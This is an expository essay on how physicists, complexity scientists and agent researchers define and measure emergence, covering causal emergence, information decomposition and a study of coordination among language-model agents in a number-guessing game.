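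Carroll and Parola turn a test that Israeli and Goldenfeld applied to cellular automata into a definition of emergence. A macro theory emerges from a micro theory if summarising the micro state and then moving the summary forward in time gives the same result as moving the micro state forward and then summarising it. The match may be approximate, and it may hold only under certain conditions. Carroll and Parola distinguish four types of emergence by how the summary treats the parts of the system.

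| Type | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | The test, with no division of the micro theory into parts | Classical mechanics from quantum mechanics, when entanglement is negligible |
| 1, local | Each macro part consists of a local group of micro parts | A fluid from molecules; a planet's centre of mass |
| 2, non-local | Macro parts, or their interactions, depend on scattered micro parts | A treaty between states |
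| 3, augmented | The macro theory has extra variables that no micro state fixes | Consciousness, on some philosophers' views |

Types 0, 1 and 2 are weak emergence in the usual sense, because the micro state determines everything. Type 3 is close to strong emergence. Carroll and Parola know of no reason in current physics to expect it among fundamental particles. They include it so that anyone who believes in it has to say what the extra variables are and when they take effect.

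They leave surprise, which depends on the observer, out of the definitions. In its place they ask how long a computer program would have to be to turn micro states into macro states. For the density of a fluid, a short formula is enough. For a glider in the Game of Life, they say, we can do little better than list the cells. (The list is itself short, so the example is not ideal.)

The mean-field magnet passes their test exactly. Each spin flips at random, with a probability that depends only on its own direction and the total magnetisation, so *Landau theory for finite-time dynamical phase transitions* (2022) can write the model's whole evolution in terms of that total. If seven of ten spins point up, it doesn't matter which seven. But the magnet passes just as well at T = 1.2, where there is no order, as at T = 0.5, and it needs only a few spins to pass. Having a macro quantity with its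 own rule is therefore different from having a phase transition, though physicists call both "emergence". On a grid where only neighbours interact, the total is no longer enough to describe the evolution, because seven up-spins in a clump evolve differently from seven scattered ones.

De Haro (2019), in *Towards a Theory of Emergence for the Physical Sciences*, distinguishes a theory's formalism, which is the bare mathematics, from its interpretation, which maps the mathematics to things in the world. Emergence requires a link, which is a many-to-one map from the formalism of a "bottom" theory to that of a "top" theory, and the top theory must contain something new. The link may be a limit, an approximation or a comparison between different states. De Haro calls the emergence epistemic if both theories refer to the same things and only the description is new, and ontological if the top theory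 refers to something that the bottom theory does not.

One of De Haro's examples involves two particles that fly along the same line, a fast one behind a slow one. As long as they have mass, the fast one catches up and they collide. As the mass goes to zero, the equations change smoothly, but massless particles all travel at the speed of light, so the one behind never reaches the one in front. Describing the massive pair and then setting the mass to zero therefore gives the wrong account of the massless pair. We have to take the limit first and then interpret the result. De Haro considers emergence ontological when interpreting before taking the limit gives a different result from interpreting after it. Carroll and Parola instead require two routes to agree, but their test concerns how states evolve, while De Haro's concerns what theories refer to.

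De Haro applies the same scheme to the ferromagnet. His bottom theory is the grid model above the critical temperature and his top theory is the same model at that temperature, where he finds two novelties, long-range correlation and spontaneous magnetisation. However, the magnetisation is still zero at the critical temperature and appears only just below it. A critic could also object that the grid model covers all temperatures, so it referred to magnetised bars from the start. De Haro can answer that emergence is always relative to a chosen starting point. He treats sound-like vibrations in a crystal this way, counting them as ontologically new relative to the same crystal when hot, but only as a new description relative to its atoms. But his verdict on the magnet then compares two conditions of one system, which does little to explain how a whole differs from its parts.

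### Does emergence rule out reduction?

The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield argues in *Less is Different* (2011) that emergence and reduction are compatible. He defines emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust compared with that of some other class of systems, such as the parts or smaller versions of the whole. He defines reduction as deduction, with the help of definitions that connect the vocabularies of two theories. He argues that we can deduce novel behaviour by taking a limit, even though a deduction's conclusion is already contained in its premises. For example, if we let the number of particles go to infinity, we can deduce a true jump in the magnetisation, which no finite number of particles would have.

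Butterfield's second claim is that a weaker version of the same behaviour appears well before the infinite limit, so infinity need not be taken too literally. Real magnets are finite, and they show a very steep change instead of a strict jump, as the table of ten to ten thousand spins illustrates. The deduction succeeds if we allow either the limit or a steep slope, and fails only if we insist on a strict jump at finite N, which may lead someone to declare the jump irreducible.

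Robert Batterman holds the opposing view. According to *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014), he accepts that reduction works where the limit is well-behaved, but thinks we should stop speaking of reduction where the limit is singular, so that the behaviour at infinity differs in kind from the behaviour as the limit is approached. His favourite example is continuous phase transitions. *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics* (2018) adds that he sees a separate, emergent theory in the "asymptotic borderland" between two theories related by a singular limit. The paper replies that a singular limit shows only that limits are the wrong way to define reduction.

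The physicists Robert Laughlin and David Pines also stress new entities and properties at higher levels. De Haro counts them, with Anderson, among the "new emergentists" and complains that this group's writings are too imprecise to yield a doctrine.

Batterman has a good point about universality. Separate deductions for iron and for a fluid would not explain why the two have the same exponents. Explaining that requires the renormalisation group, which compares whole families of systems. But its steps are calculations that start from the interactions of the parts, so needing it is hardly a failure of deduction. Butterfield has the better case on the magnet, because a finite magnet behaves more and more like the infinite one as spins are added. The remaining dispute is partly about the word "reduction". Even De Haro, who agrees that emergence and reduction are compatible, does not count the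 link in his ferromagnet example as a reduction, because it involves infinities.

### What the concept leaves out

In these accounts, emergence does not have to be surprising. A student can predict a magnet's behavior by solving m = tanh(m/T), and its order is still emergent. The order does not need a function either. Alignment lowers the energy but does nothing useful for the spins. Nor do the spins adapt, since they follow the same rule at every temperature. The transition does not require a designer, and it is the same in a lump of ore as in an alloy whose composition and temperature an engineer has chosen.

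Because the concept places few requirements on the parts, physicists can look for order parameters in flocks of birds or populations of language models as well as in iron. Anderson was more cautious about such extensions. He speculated that living things go beyond crystals by adding stored information, regular timing and specialised functions. He also warned that there may be no useful parallel between how complexity arises in simple matter and how it arises in biology and culture.

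## What do complexity scientists mean by emergence, and how do they measure it?

Complexity scientists usually call a pattern emergent if a description of the whole system gives them something that a description of its parts does not. They disagree about what the whole-system description must add. Some look for a macro description that predicts its own future more efficiently than the micro description does. Others look for more reliable links between cause and effect at the macro level, or for information that no single part carries. Each idea has its own formula, so we can apply them all to the same small examples, and the results often differ.

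### Patterns that the system itself uses

The physicist James Crutchfield wanted to define emergence without relying on an outside observer. In *The Calculi of Emergence*, Crutchfield (1994) separates three meanings of the word. In the intuitive meaning, something new appears that is not explicit in the system's governing equations. He finds this too loose because almost anything that changes over time would qualify.

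In the second meaning, pattern formation, an observer finds organisation in a system, such as rolls in a heated fluid. The organisation is new to the observer, who usually guesses at a pattern and checks whether it fits. Crutchfield includes order parameters, the quantities that describe states of matter, because physicists have to invent one when a new state appears. Observers can also miss patterns they do not expect. Some scientists long denied that there were any in the Belousov-Zhabotinsky reaction, a chemical reaction now known for its spiral waves.

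The third meaning, intrinsic emergence, requires the system itself to use the pattern. In Crutchfield's example, a market, prices arise from the decisions of many traders, who then use those prices to decide what to produce and buy. An ant trail also fits, since the ants that make it follow it to food. A magnet fits badly because Crutchfield requires an increase in the system's capacity to process information. Each spin responds to the average of the others, but the magnet gains no new ability from being magnetised.

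### Predicting more with less

Detecting such an increase requires a measure of how much structure a process has. Crutchfield's measure is based on prediction. Suppose we record a process as a series of symbols. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. A fair coin has only one causal state, because past flips don't affect the probabilities of future ones. A series that alternates between A and B has two, because the last symbol determines the next one.

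The statistical complexity of a process is the entropy of its causal states, or the average number of bits needed to record which state the process is in. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The coin has a statistical complexity of 0 bits, the alternating series 1 bit, and a series that repeats every four steps 2 bits. Pure randomness scores zero and simple repetition scores low, while processes that mix order and chance can score high. According to *Computational Mechanics*, an earlier proposal also measured complexity by the information needed for optimal prediction, but did not define "optimal prediction".

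Cosma Rohilla Shalizi defined emergence in terms of predictive efficiency, a definition that *Properties of Persistent Mutual Information and Emergence* (2012) traces to his 2001 doctoral thesis. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore define predictive efficiency as the ratio E/C. The statistical complexity, C, is how much we have to remember about the past to predict the future, and the predictive information, E, is how many bits of information the past gives about the future. E is never larger than C. A macro process emerges from a micro process if it is a coarse-graining of the micro process and has a higher predictive efficiency.

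In a hypothetical example, two robots do not interact. The first alternates strictly between working and charging, while the second repeats its last choice 90% of the time.

| What we record | Bits to remember (C) | Bits about the future (E) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both robots | 2 | 1.53 | 0.77 |
| The first robot only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The second robot only | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Recording only the first robot raises the efficiency from 0.77 to 1, so that robot's behaviour "emerges" from the pair's. Recording only the second lowers the efficiency, which Crutchfield calls submergence.

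Shalizi and Moore's example is a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature and pressure. Its internal energy fluctuates slightly, and specifying it takes 33.3 bits. Each millisecond adds 4.4 bits of uncertainty, so 28.9 of the 33.3 bits are useful for prediction, an efficiency of 0.87. Specifying every molecule takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of them help to predict the state a nanosecond later. The shorter interval raises the molecular description's efficiency, which would be close to zero over a full millisecond, a million times longer.

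The argon result matches the common intuition that thermodynamics emerges from the motion of molecules. But the two-robot example shows a weakness in the definition, which doesn't require the macro description to cover the whole system. Ignoring a noisy part can therefore be enough to count as emergence. Christen and Franklin add that somebody has to choose the new variables, and that different choices could yield different emergent processes. They also reject the view that Shalizi merely clarified Crutchfield's idea. Crutchfield's intrinsic emergence is a change in a system over time, while Shalizi compares two descriptions of a system at one stage of its history.

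### A survey at the Santa Fe Institute

Christen and Franklin also asked people at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complexity research in New Mexico, what they thought emergence was. Replies came from 32 of the 60 students at its 2002 summer school, but only 6 of 50 researchers. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what people in the field think, and almost no evidence of what its senior members think.

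Among the students, 93% agreed that emergence was important for complexity science and that the field should try to quantify it, as did four of the six researchers. But 15% of the students and two of the researchers called "emergence" a buzzword to avoid, and 22% of the students saw it as a filler term to replace once someone understands the phenomenon. The students split almost evenly over whether emergent phenomena are already reducible to the lower level, will become so, or never will. Most respondents thought that emergence requires downward causation, but they meant feedback and organisation among the parts, which break no lower-level law.

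More than 60% of each group applied the word "emergence" to consciousness, self-organisation, agent-based models and cellular automata. Disagreement about its meaning has continued, and Carroll and Parola open their 2024 paper by remarking that everyone considers emergence important but not everyone means the same thing by it.

### Effective information

In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel measures causation rather than prediction. He sets a system to each of its possible states equally often and records the state that follows. He then calculates the mutual information between the two, which is the average number of bits we learn about one state by knowing the other, and calls the result effective information. If a macro description has more effective information than the micro description, the system shows what Hoel calls causal emergence.

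His simplest example has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, the system moves to one of those three at random, while state 4 always leads back to itself. We can calculate the effective information in three steps:

1. With all four starting states equally likely, all four next states are equally likely too. That is 2 bits of uncertainty.
2. If we know that the system started in state 4, no uncertainty remains. If it started in one of the others, three next states are possible, which leaves log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The average over all four starts is 1.19 bits.
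3. Knowing the start therefore removes 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits of uncertainty.

Merging states 1, 2 and 3 into one leaves a system with two states, each of which always leads to itself. If both are equally likely at the start, knowing the starting state removes all the uncertainty about the next state, which is 1 bit. That is 0.19 bits more than in the micro description.

Hoel explains the gain by comparing the system to a noisy communication channel. A sender who uses all four states as symbols can transmit a twelve-bit message in six steps, but the first three symbols get mixed up. With only the two merged states, the message takes twelve steps and arrives without errors. Merging works like an error-correcting code, which gives up some possible messages so that the rest arrive intact. The benefit grows with the noise. If 99 states mix at random and one never changes, the micro description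 has only 0.08 bits of effective information, while the merged description still has 1 bit.

Most ways of merging states reduce effective information. For example, grouping state 1 with 2 and state 3 with 4 lowers it from 0.81 to 0.08 bits. This grouping also fails Israeli and Goldenfeld's consistency test, because states 3 and 4 are grouped together but lead to different futures.

Causal emergence can occur in deterministic systems. Hoel describes six logic gates that each switch on only if both inputs are on. Every state has one successor, but many states share a successor, so a given effect could have had several causes. The gates have 2.43 bits of effective information, and the best macro description has 3 bits. No macro description can have more effective information than the micro description if each micro state leads to its own unique next state. The same is true of noisy systems whose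 transitions are sufficiently symmetrical. For example, a system that is equally likely to move to any of its states, wherever it starts, has 0 bits at every level.

The measure is hard to apply to large systems. *Emergence* (2025) notes that researchers must either fix a coarse-graining in advance or search for the one with the most effective information. Even a system with eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways. Researchers have still used Hoel's approach on real data, including networks of interacting proteins from more than 1,800 species. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes later versions of the search in which the macro states must also predict the micro states to a set accuracy.

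### Does the gain come from the inputs?

In the four-state example, the micro and macro calculations weight the starting states differently. Starting in each macro state half the time means starting in state 4 half the time and in each of the other three states a sixth of the time. If we use these same weights at the micro level, the uncertainty about the next state is 1.79 bits, of which 0.79 remain once we know the starting state. The difference is 1 bit, the same as at the macro level.

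So the gain came from using state 4 more often, and merging the other three added nothing. In general, if both levels receive the same inputs, the macro level can never have more mutual information than the micro level, because a summary cannot contain information that the details lack. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) credits the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with raising this as a possible criticism. The paper accepts the mathematics but reports that other measures of causation still show gains when both levels use naturally occurring inputs.

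Hoel had always been open about the change of inputs. In 2016 he wrote that a macro model "warps" the input distribution, and he compared finding the best macro model to finding a channel's capacity, the most information it can carry with the best choice of inputs. In the four-state example, that capacity is 1 bit. The critics point out that the micro model can also reach 1 bit if its inputs are chosen well.

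Hoel (2025) gives two replies in *Causal Emergence 2.0*. First, he defends separate inputs for each level, arguing that if the levels had to share inputs, the strength of the causal link between a light switch and a bulb would depend on how many atoms each contains. Second, he replaces effective information with measures that can show a gain without separate inputs. These measures combine sufficiency (how certain the effect is given the cause) with necessity (how unlikely the effect would be without that cause). One version equals the mutual information divided by its maximum for that number of states.

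With the critics' inputs, the four-state system has 1 bit out of a possible 2 at the micro level, a score of 0.5. The merged system has 1 bit out of a possible 1, a score of 1. The merged system therefore still scores higher when both levels receive the same inputs, as Hoel says. But the gain is now in the proportion of possible bits, and the critics never denied that the macro description has a higher proportion. It still contains no more information about what happens next than the micro description does.

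In the new theory, Hoel also no longer looks for a single best level. He merges states step by step and measures the gain from each step. He defines emergent complexity as the entropy of the steps' shares of the total gain. It is zero if one step produces the whole gain, and 2 bits if four steps contribute equally. In his comparison of two similar eight-state systems, the one with structure at intermediate levels scored 2.07 bits and the other 1.67. These figures depend on the chosen sequence of mergers, and Hoel has not yet found a way to combine all the possible sequences.

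By Shalizi and Moore's definition, however, nothing emerges in the four-state system. Histories that end in state 1, 2 or 3 lead to the same probabilities for the future, so they already form one causal state. Someone who watches the micro states needs to remember only whether the system is in state 4, and all of that information helps predict the future. Merging therefore doesn't raise the predictive efficiency, which is 1 both before and after.

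### Information that several parts carry only together

A third approach is to identify where the information about a target is located, without judging which level is better. Suppose two lights are each on or off at random, and a bell rings if exactly one of them is on (a rule logicians call exclusive-or). If we see only one light, the bell is still equally likely to ring or stay silent, so either light alone gives us 0 bits of information about the bell. Both lights together give us 1 bit, which is all the information there is about whether it rings.

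Partial information decomposition is a method of sorting such cases. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain that it divides what two sources tell us about a target into four amounts:

total = redundancy + unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + synergy

Redundancy is information that both sources carry, and synergy is information available only from the two together.

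| Target | First source tells | Second source tells | Both tell | Type of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bell (exclusive-or) | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | Synergy |
| A bit that both sources copy | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundancy |
| A bit that only the first source copies | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Unique to the first |

Researchers can measure three amounts: the information each of the two sources provides alone, and the information both provide together. Since there are four unknowns, they need an additional rule for calculating one of them. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two amounts that the sources provide separately. It gives the expected answers in the table, but researchers have proposed several other rules, and some of the principles behind them contradict one another.

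With many sources, the number of terms grows so fast that a full decomposition is impractical for six or more. Fernando Rosas, Pedro Mediano and colleagues therefore proposed a simpler test in 2020. It requires a macro variable V that one can calculate from the current states of the parts, X₁ to Xₙ:

score = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(Xₙ now; V next)]

I stands for mutual information. The score is the information the macro variable carries about its own future, minus the sum of the information each part carries about that future. A positive score means there is synergy, but a negative score is inconclusive because the calculation subtracts shared information once for each part that carries it.

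In a thought experiment, there are several groups of eleven robots, and each robot shows a red or a blue light. In one group, the robots choose their colours at random every round, except that an even number of red lights always stays even and an odd number always stays odd. In the other groups, the majority colour never changes, but the robots may take turns being in the minority.

| Group of eleven robots | V | V tells about its future | Sum of what the robots tell | Score |
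|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours, but the number of reds stays even or odd | Even or odd | 1 bit | 0 bits | +1 |
| Each robot shows the majority colour 60% of the time | Majority colour | 1 bit | 0.32 bits | +0.68 |
| Each robot shows the majority colour 90% of the time | Majority colour | 1 bit | 5.84 bits | −4.84 |
| All robots always show the same colour | Common colour | 1 bit | 11 bits | −10 |

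Any group of n identical, unchanging copies scores 1 − n. Agreement therefore lowers the score, and the score for eleven robots turns negative once each robot is in the majority more than about 68% of the time. The mean-field magnet at a temperature of 0.9 has 76% of its spins in the majority, so a thousand such spins would score about −204. The textbook ordered state in physics fails this test, and so would a group of agents that has reached a consensus. The group with the highest score in the table looks completely disordered unless an observer counts the lights.

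Hoel also objects to any measure that relies on observed data. If the eleven identical robots happened to be red in every run, their colour would never vary, so every amount of information would be zero, even though the mechanism that copies the colour would be the same. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) tries to combine the two approaches by setting the sources to all their possible states equally often, as Hoel does, before decomposing the information.

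### Ten language-model agents guess a number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these measures to groups of ten agents, each running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In every round, each agent chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeded if the sum matched a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know the group's size or one another's guesses. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

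Agents that all behave alike usually fail this game. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 173. If everyone guesses 17, the total is 170, and if everyone guesses 18, it is 180. The group then alternates between the two indefinitely. To succeed, the agents have to make different guesses, for example with seven guessing 17 and three guessing 18. In 7,150 preliminary runs with groups of 3 to 15 agents, each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8%.

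Riedl compared three prompts, with 200 groups for each:

- **Plain:** the rules of the game and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range.
- **Persona:** the same, plus an invented identity for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music.
- **Theory of mind:** a persona, plus an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to adjust one's own guess to complement theirs.

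He recorded how far each agent's guess was from an equal share of the target, and reduced this to two values, high or low. The macro variable was the group's error. He then applied the score of Rosas and colleagues and two further tests. One, which he calls emergence capacity, measures the synergy between two agents' current guesses in predicting their joint next guesses. The other measures how well three agents together predict the group's next error, and how much they improve on the prediction from the best pair among them.

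Short runs produce spurious information, so Riedl compared the results with several null models, which show what to expect without coordination. In one, he shuffled the guesses among the agents within each round, which destroys stable roles. In another, he shuffled blocks of rounds, which disrupts how guesses follow one another. He also simulated agents that search for the midpoint mechanically, without coordinating.

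| Result | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above its shuffled baseline (p-value) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents predict the group's error (p-value) | 0.97 | 0.85 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Riedl concludes that groups of language-model agents can show emergence, and that prompts can steer its form. The third row supports the claim about steering, because the agents' guesses predicted how the group would do next only with the theory-of-mind prompt. Agents in these groups also differed from one another most consistently. Their roles were partly programmed, since the prompt instructed them to complement the others, but it didn't assign particular roles to particular agents.

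The evidence for synergy is less clear. Only about 3.5% of the groups had a significant score individually, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. The result is highly significant only when Riedl pools all the groups, so it indicates a slight general tendency but doesn't show which groups have synergy. A corrected score above zero shows that a group did better than its shuffled versions, which is a weaker result than passing the original test. With two values per variable, the original score cannot exceed 1 bit, yet some corrected scores reach 4.9, so the shuffled scores in those groups must be far below zero.

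The choice of null model can reverse the ranking of the prompts. When Riedl used three values per variable instead of two and removed each agent's trend over time, emergence capacity was significant with the plain and persona prompts but not with theory of mind. When he compared the same data with the mechanical agents, it was significant only for the theory-of-mind groups. He considers the second comparison stricter because it accounts for what agents would do by following the feedback independently.

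In the theory-of-mind groups, three agents predicted the group's error no better than the best pair among them. Riedl compares this to a mean field in physics, because each agent responds to the total rather than to particular agents. The agents' coordination therefore relies largely on shared information, which lowers the score proposed by Rosas and colleagues.

It is also unclear how much the coordination helped. Success rates did not differ significantly across the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl interprets this to mean that agents need to share a goal and also contribute different things. The theory-of-mind prompt may have improved performance by increasing synergy, but this effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

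Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, succeeded in at most 14% of its runs with any prompt and mostly swung between too high and too low. The other three succeeded in 51% to 75%. Agents running on Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before answering, often repeated the same reasoning as they tried to reconcile the feedback with their own search. One wrote that 8 was too low and 9 too high, then went back to reread the instructions. Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they started reconsidering it. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not apply to newer ones. They also may not apply to other kinds of teamwork, because the game is a single task that rewards complementary guesses.

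### Should claims of emergence require synergy?

Researchers use "emergence" and "synergy" for interactions inside a language model, for teams of agents that outperform single agents, and for people who do better with AI than without it. In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas argued that nobody can compare or properly dispute these claims without a common criterion. They proposed calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task.

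If emergence requires synergy, a team's better performance would not be enough to show it. If one agent in a team of ten knows the answer and the others adopt it, the team outperforms its average member, but the information is unique to that agent. If all ten know the answer, the information is redundant. It is synergistic only if the answer depends on combining what the agents know.

Riedl and Rosas apply the same reasoning inside language models. They cite Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, who studied attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Pairs of heads in the middle layers showed more synergy, and pairs in the early and late layers showed more redundancy. Untrained networks with random settings did not have this pattern. Disabling the synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling the redundant ones, which is better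 evidence that synergy matters than a correlation would be.

A drawback of the proposal is that it doesn't count perfect consensus as emergence. If every agent always holds the same opinion, we can learn the group's opinion from any one of them, so there is no synergy. A physicist would call the same state a clear case of order emerging from interaction. Riedl and Rosas's concept suits division of labour, but people who study conventions or herding would need a different one.

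The result also depends on several choices that the theory leaves open, as Riedl and Rosas acknowledge. One is what counts as a part. In the bell example, the two lights carry synergy. But if we described the same pair by the facts "the first light is on" and "the lights differ", we could tell from the second fact alone whether the bell rings. In a group of agents, the agents are the natural parts, but in a language model the parts could be neurons, attention heads or whole layers.

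The target and the time lag matter too. On the ant bridge, an observer can learn little about which branch will win from any one of the first few ants, but more by combining their choices. Once one branch has taken over, almost any ant's choice shows which branch won. A researcher could therefore find synergy early in the experiment and redundancy later.

The rule for measuring redundancy can by itself determine whether a system is counted as having synergy. Suppose two agents ignore each other, and each repeats its own earlier choice, high or low. Each agent's earlier choice gives 1 bit of information about the pair's next choices, and together they give 2. Intuitively, each bit is unique to one agent. But the common rule sets redundancy to the smaller of the agents' individual amounts, which is 1 bit. That leaves no unique information, so the remaining bit counts as synergy even though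 the agents have no connection.

Riedl's emergence capacity test has this form because its target is the joint next state of two agents, and both of his redundancy rules give this answer. He calls the common rule cautious because it tends to overestimate redundancy. With two sources, however, the four amounts must add up to the same total, and every extra bit of redundancy also adds a bit of synergy. The test therefore depends heavily on null models that can distinguish real coordination from agents merely persisting in their own habits.

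## How does the agent literature define emergence?

Some definitions of emergence in the agent literature depend on facts such as what the agents' code contains or what the designer wanted the system to do. People who program robots or simulations can look up these facts, which have no equivalent in an ant colony or a magnet. Other definitions would apply equally well to a gas. The definitions disagree most about whether emergence requires an observer, interaction between the parts, a useful function, or the absence of a central controller.

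### A pattern that no part represents

De Wolf and Holvoet surveyed the literature to find a working definition for engineers of agent systems. By their definition, a system exhibits emergence when coherent "emergents" at the macro level arise dynamically from interactions between the parts at the micro level, and are novel with respect to the individual parts. An emergent can be a property, a behaviour, a structure or a pattern. De Wolf and Holvoet keep this separate from self-organisation, which other authors often treat as a synonym. They explain the definition through eight characteristics, all of which the ants on the two equal bridges show:

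| Characteristic | What it requires | On the ant bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-macro effect | What the parts do produces something at the macro level | Crossings and marks lead to lopsided traffic |
| Radical novelty | No part has an explicit representation of the global behaviour | No ant has a record of the traffic |
| Coherence | The parts are correlated, and the pattern persists | Most ants choose the same branch, and the trail outlasts each crossing |
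| Interacting parts | The parts affect one another instead of merely acting in parallel | Ants smell the pheromone of earlier ants |
| Dynamical | The pattern arises as the system evolves | Both branches carry similar traffic at first |
| Decentralised control | No single part directs the whole | No ant directs the others |
| Two-way link | The pattern also influences the parts | The trail attracts ants |
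| Robustness and flexibility | Damage weakens the pattern gradually, and parts are replaceable | Losing one ant makes almost no difference |

"Radical novelty" is a weaker condition than it sounds. De Wolf and Holvoet say that emergents are not reducible to the parts, but also that the behaviour of the parts implicitly contains the global behaviour if we study the parts in the context of the system. For the ants, that context includes their responses to one another's marks.

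De Wolf and Holvoet present decentralised control as a consequence of novelty, but it is better treated as a separate requirement. They argue that a central controller needs a representation of the global behaviour, such as a plan, so if no part has one, no part can be in control. *Self-organization in multi-agent systems* (Di Marzo Serugendo, Gleizes and Karageorgos, 2005) describes termites that build arches at an equal distance from their queen, guided by the pheromone she gives off. The paper classifies this as internal central control, yet the queen does not need a plan of the circle to give off pheromone.

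The same applies to robustness, which De Wolf and Holvoet derive from decentralised control and the lack of any global representation. A robot that relays all of a team's radio messages may control no other robot and hold no representation of the overall task, but the team still fails without it.

### Surprise as a test

In the late 1990s, three researchers in artificial life, the field that builds systems with lifelike behaviour, complained that their colleagues used "emergence" too freely. A programmer whose banking software does something unexpected reaches for the debugger, they observed, whereas a researcher whose simulated creatures do so may report "emergent behavior" and move on. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, therefore proposed a test with three conditions:

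1. **Design.** A designer has built the system by describing local interactions between its components in a language L1.
2. **Observation.** An observer knows the design fully, but describes the global behaviour of the running system in a language L2.
3. **Surprise.** The two languages differ, and the causal link between the interactions and the global behaviour is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

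The designer and the observer can be the same person. The test is modeled on Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, which also relies on a human judge instead of a formal definition.

Langton's ant, a simulated ant on a grid of black and white cells, is one system that passes the test. When the ant lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. When it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. Within tens of thousands of moves, the ant begins to build a "highway", a repeating strip of fixed width that extends indefinitely in one direction. The system has only one agent, which interacts only with the grid, so the test does not require a multi-agent system.

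The roboticist Luc Steels gave a robot one behaviour that seeks walls and another that avoids obstacles, and he considered the resulting wall-following emergent. Ronald and colleagues disagreed because anyone who knows about the two behaviours can easily deduce that the robot will follow walls.

The main weakness of the test is that its result can change as people learn more about a system, even if the system stays the same. In 1987, Craig Reynolds published a simulation of flocking in which each bird avoids crowding its neighbours, matches their average heading, and moves towards their average position. The simulated flock parts around an obstacle and reunites behind it. Ronald and colleagues thought that this was a clear case of emergence in 1987 but that it might no longer pass the test in 1999, because the technique had become common in computer graphics.

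Ronald and colleagues accept that whether a system counts as emergent depends on the observer's sophistication. They add that people are easily surprised, and that the difficulty of closing the gap between the two languages matters more. *Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) illustrates this with an imaginary robot that clears rubbish from offices at night. Its engineer produced the control program by artificial evolution, which repeatedly varies programs and keeps the ones that perform best. Tests show that the robot picks up 72% of the rubbish, but the engineer cannot fully explain its performance in terms of sensors and motors. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise" because the engineer expects the robot to work but is still amazed whenever she thinks hard about how it does so.

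A lasting gap in understanding is a better criterion of emergence than a moment of amazement because it has practical consequences. Engineers can trust a conventional design when a well-understood theory covers it. Without such a theory they must rely on testing, so Ronald and Sipper recommend a stricter review of the tests for any product that uses an emergent technique. Even this kind of emergence can fade as engineers gain experience with the technique.

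### A function that nobody built in

Steels was mainly interested in getting robots to do something useful. In *Cooperation Between Distributed Agents Through Self-Organisation*, Steels calls a function emergent if it arises as a side effect of the system's internal dynamics or its interaction with the environment, and not through explicit design. A geodesic dome like Buckminster Fuller's is an example of a function that comes from internal dynamics. Its parts hold one another in balance, and it suddenly becomes able to carry weight when the builders add the last one, whereas a brick building can carry a load because each brick is rigid. Steels's example of a function that comes from the environment is a kind of worm that cannot move forward by itself. In water of a certain density, its skin starts to contract and stretch, which drives it along.

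Steels's main case study is a group of robots that collect rock samples on a distant planet and bring them to a vehicle. In the simplest version, each robot moves in random directions, turns away from obstacles, picks up a sample when it senses one, and drops it at the vehicle. Steels simulated this with 100 samples and between 8 and 256 robots. With more robots, the average time to find a sample fell, but the average time to bring one back did not, because each robot still had to find the vehicle by chance on its own. Steels therefore wanted the robots to form a path between the samples and the vehicle. The path should appear when there are samples to collect, reinforce itself, and disappear once they are gone, without any robot being assigned to lay it out.

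Steels later dropped the requirement of a function. In a passage that Ronald and colleagues cite, he calls a behaviour emergent if describing it requires categories that are not needed to describe the components. The robot's wall following qualifies because the robot neither senses its distance from the wall nor uses it as a category. By 1997, according to *Artificiality in Social Sciences*, he considered such a change of language sufficient for emergence. This makes the concept far broader. Pressure and temperature would both qualify, because we can describe a molecule without mentioning either, although the same work gives temperature as an example of "trivial emergence".

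A working group in AgentLink, a European network of agent researchers, spent 18 months on common definitions. Its report, by Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues, includes an operational definition of emergence from a team at the French computing institute IRIT. Under this definition, the system's function must emerge, and a relevant user must judge that function adequate. The function counts as emergent only if the coding does not rely on any knowledge of what it is. The code should instead contain mechanisms that let the system adapt to its environment until it performs adequately.

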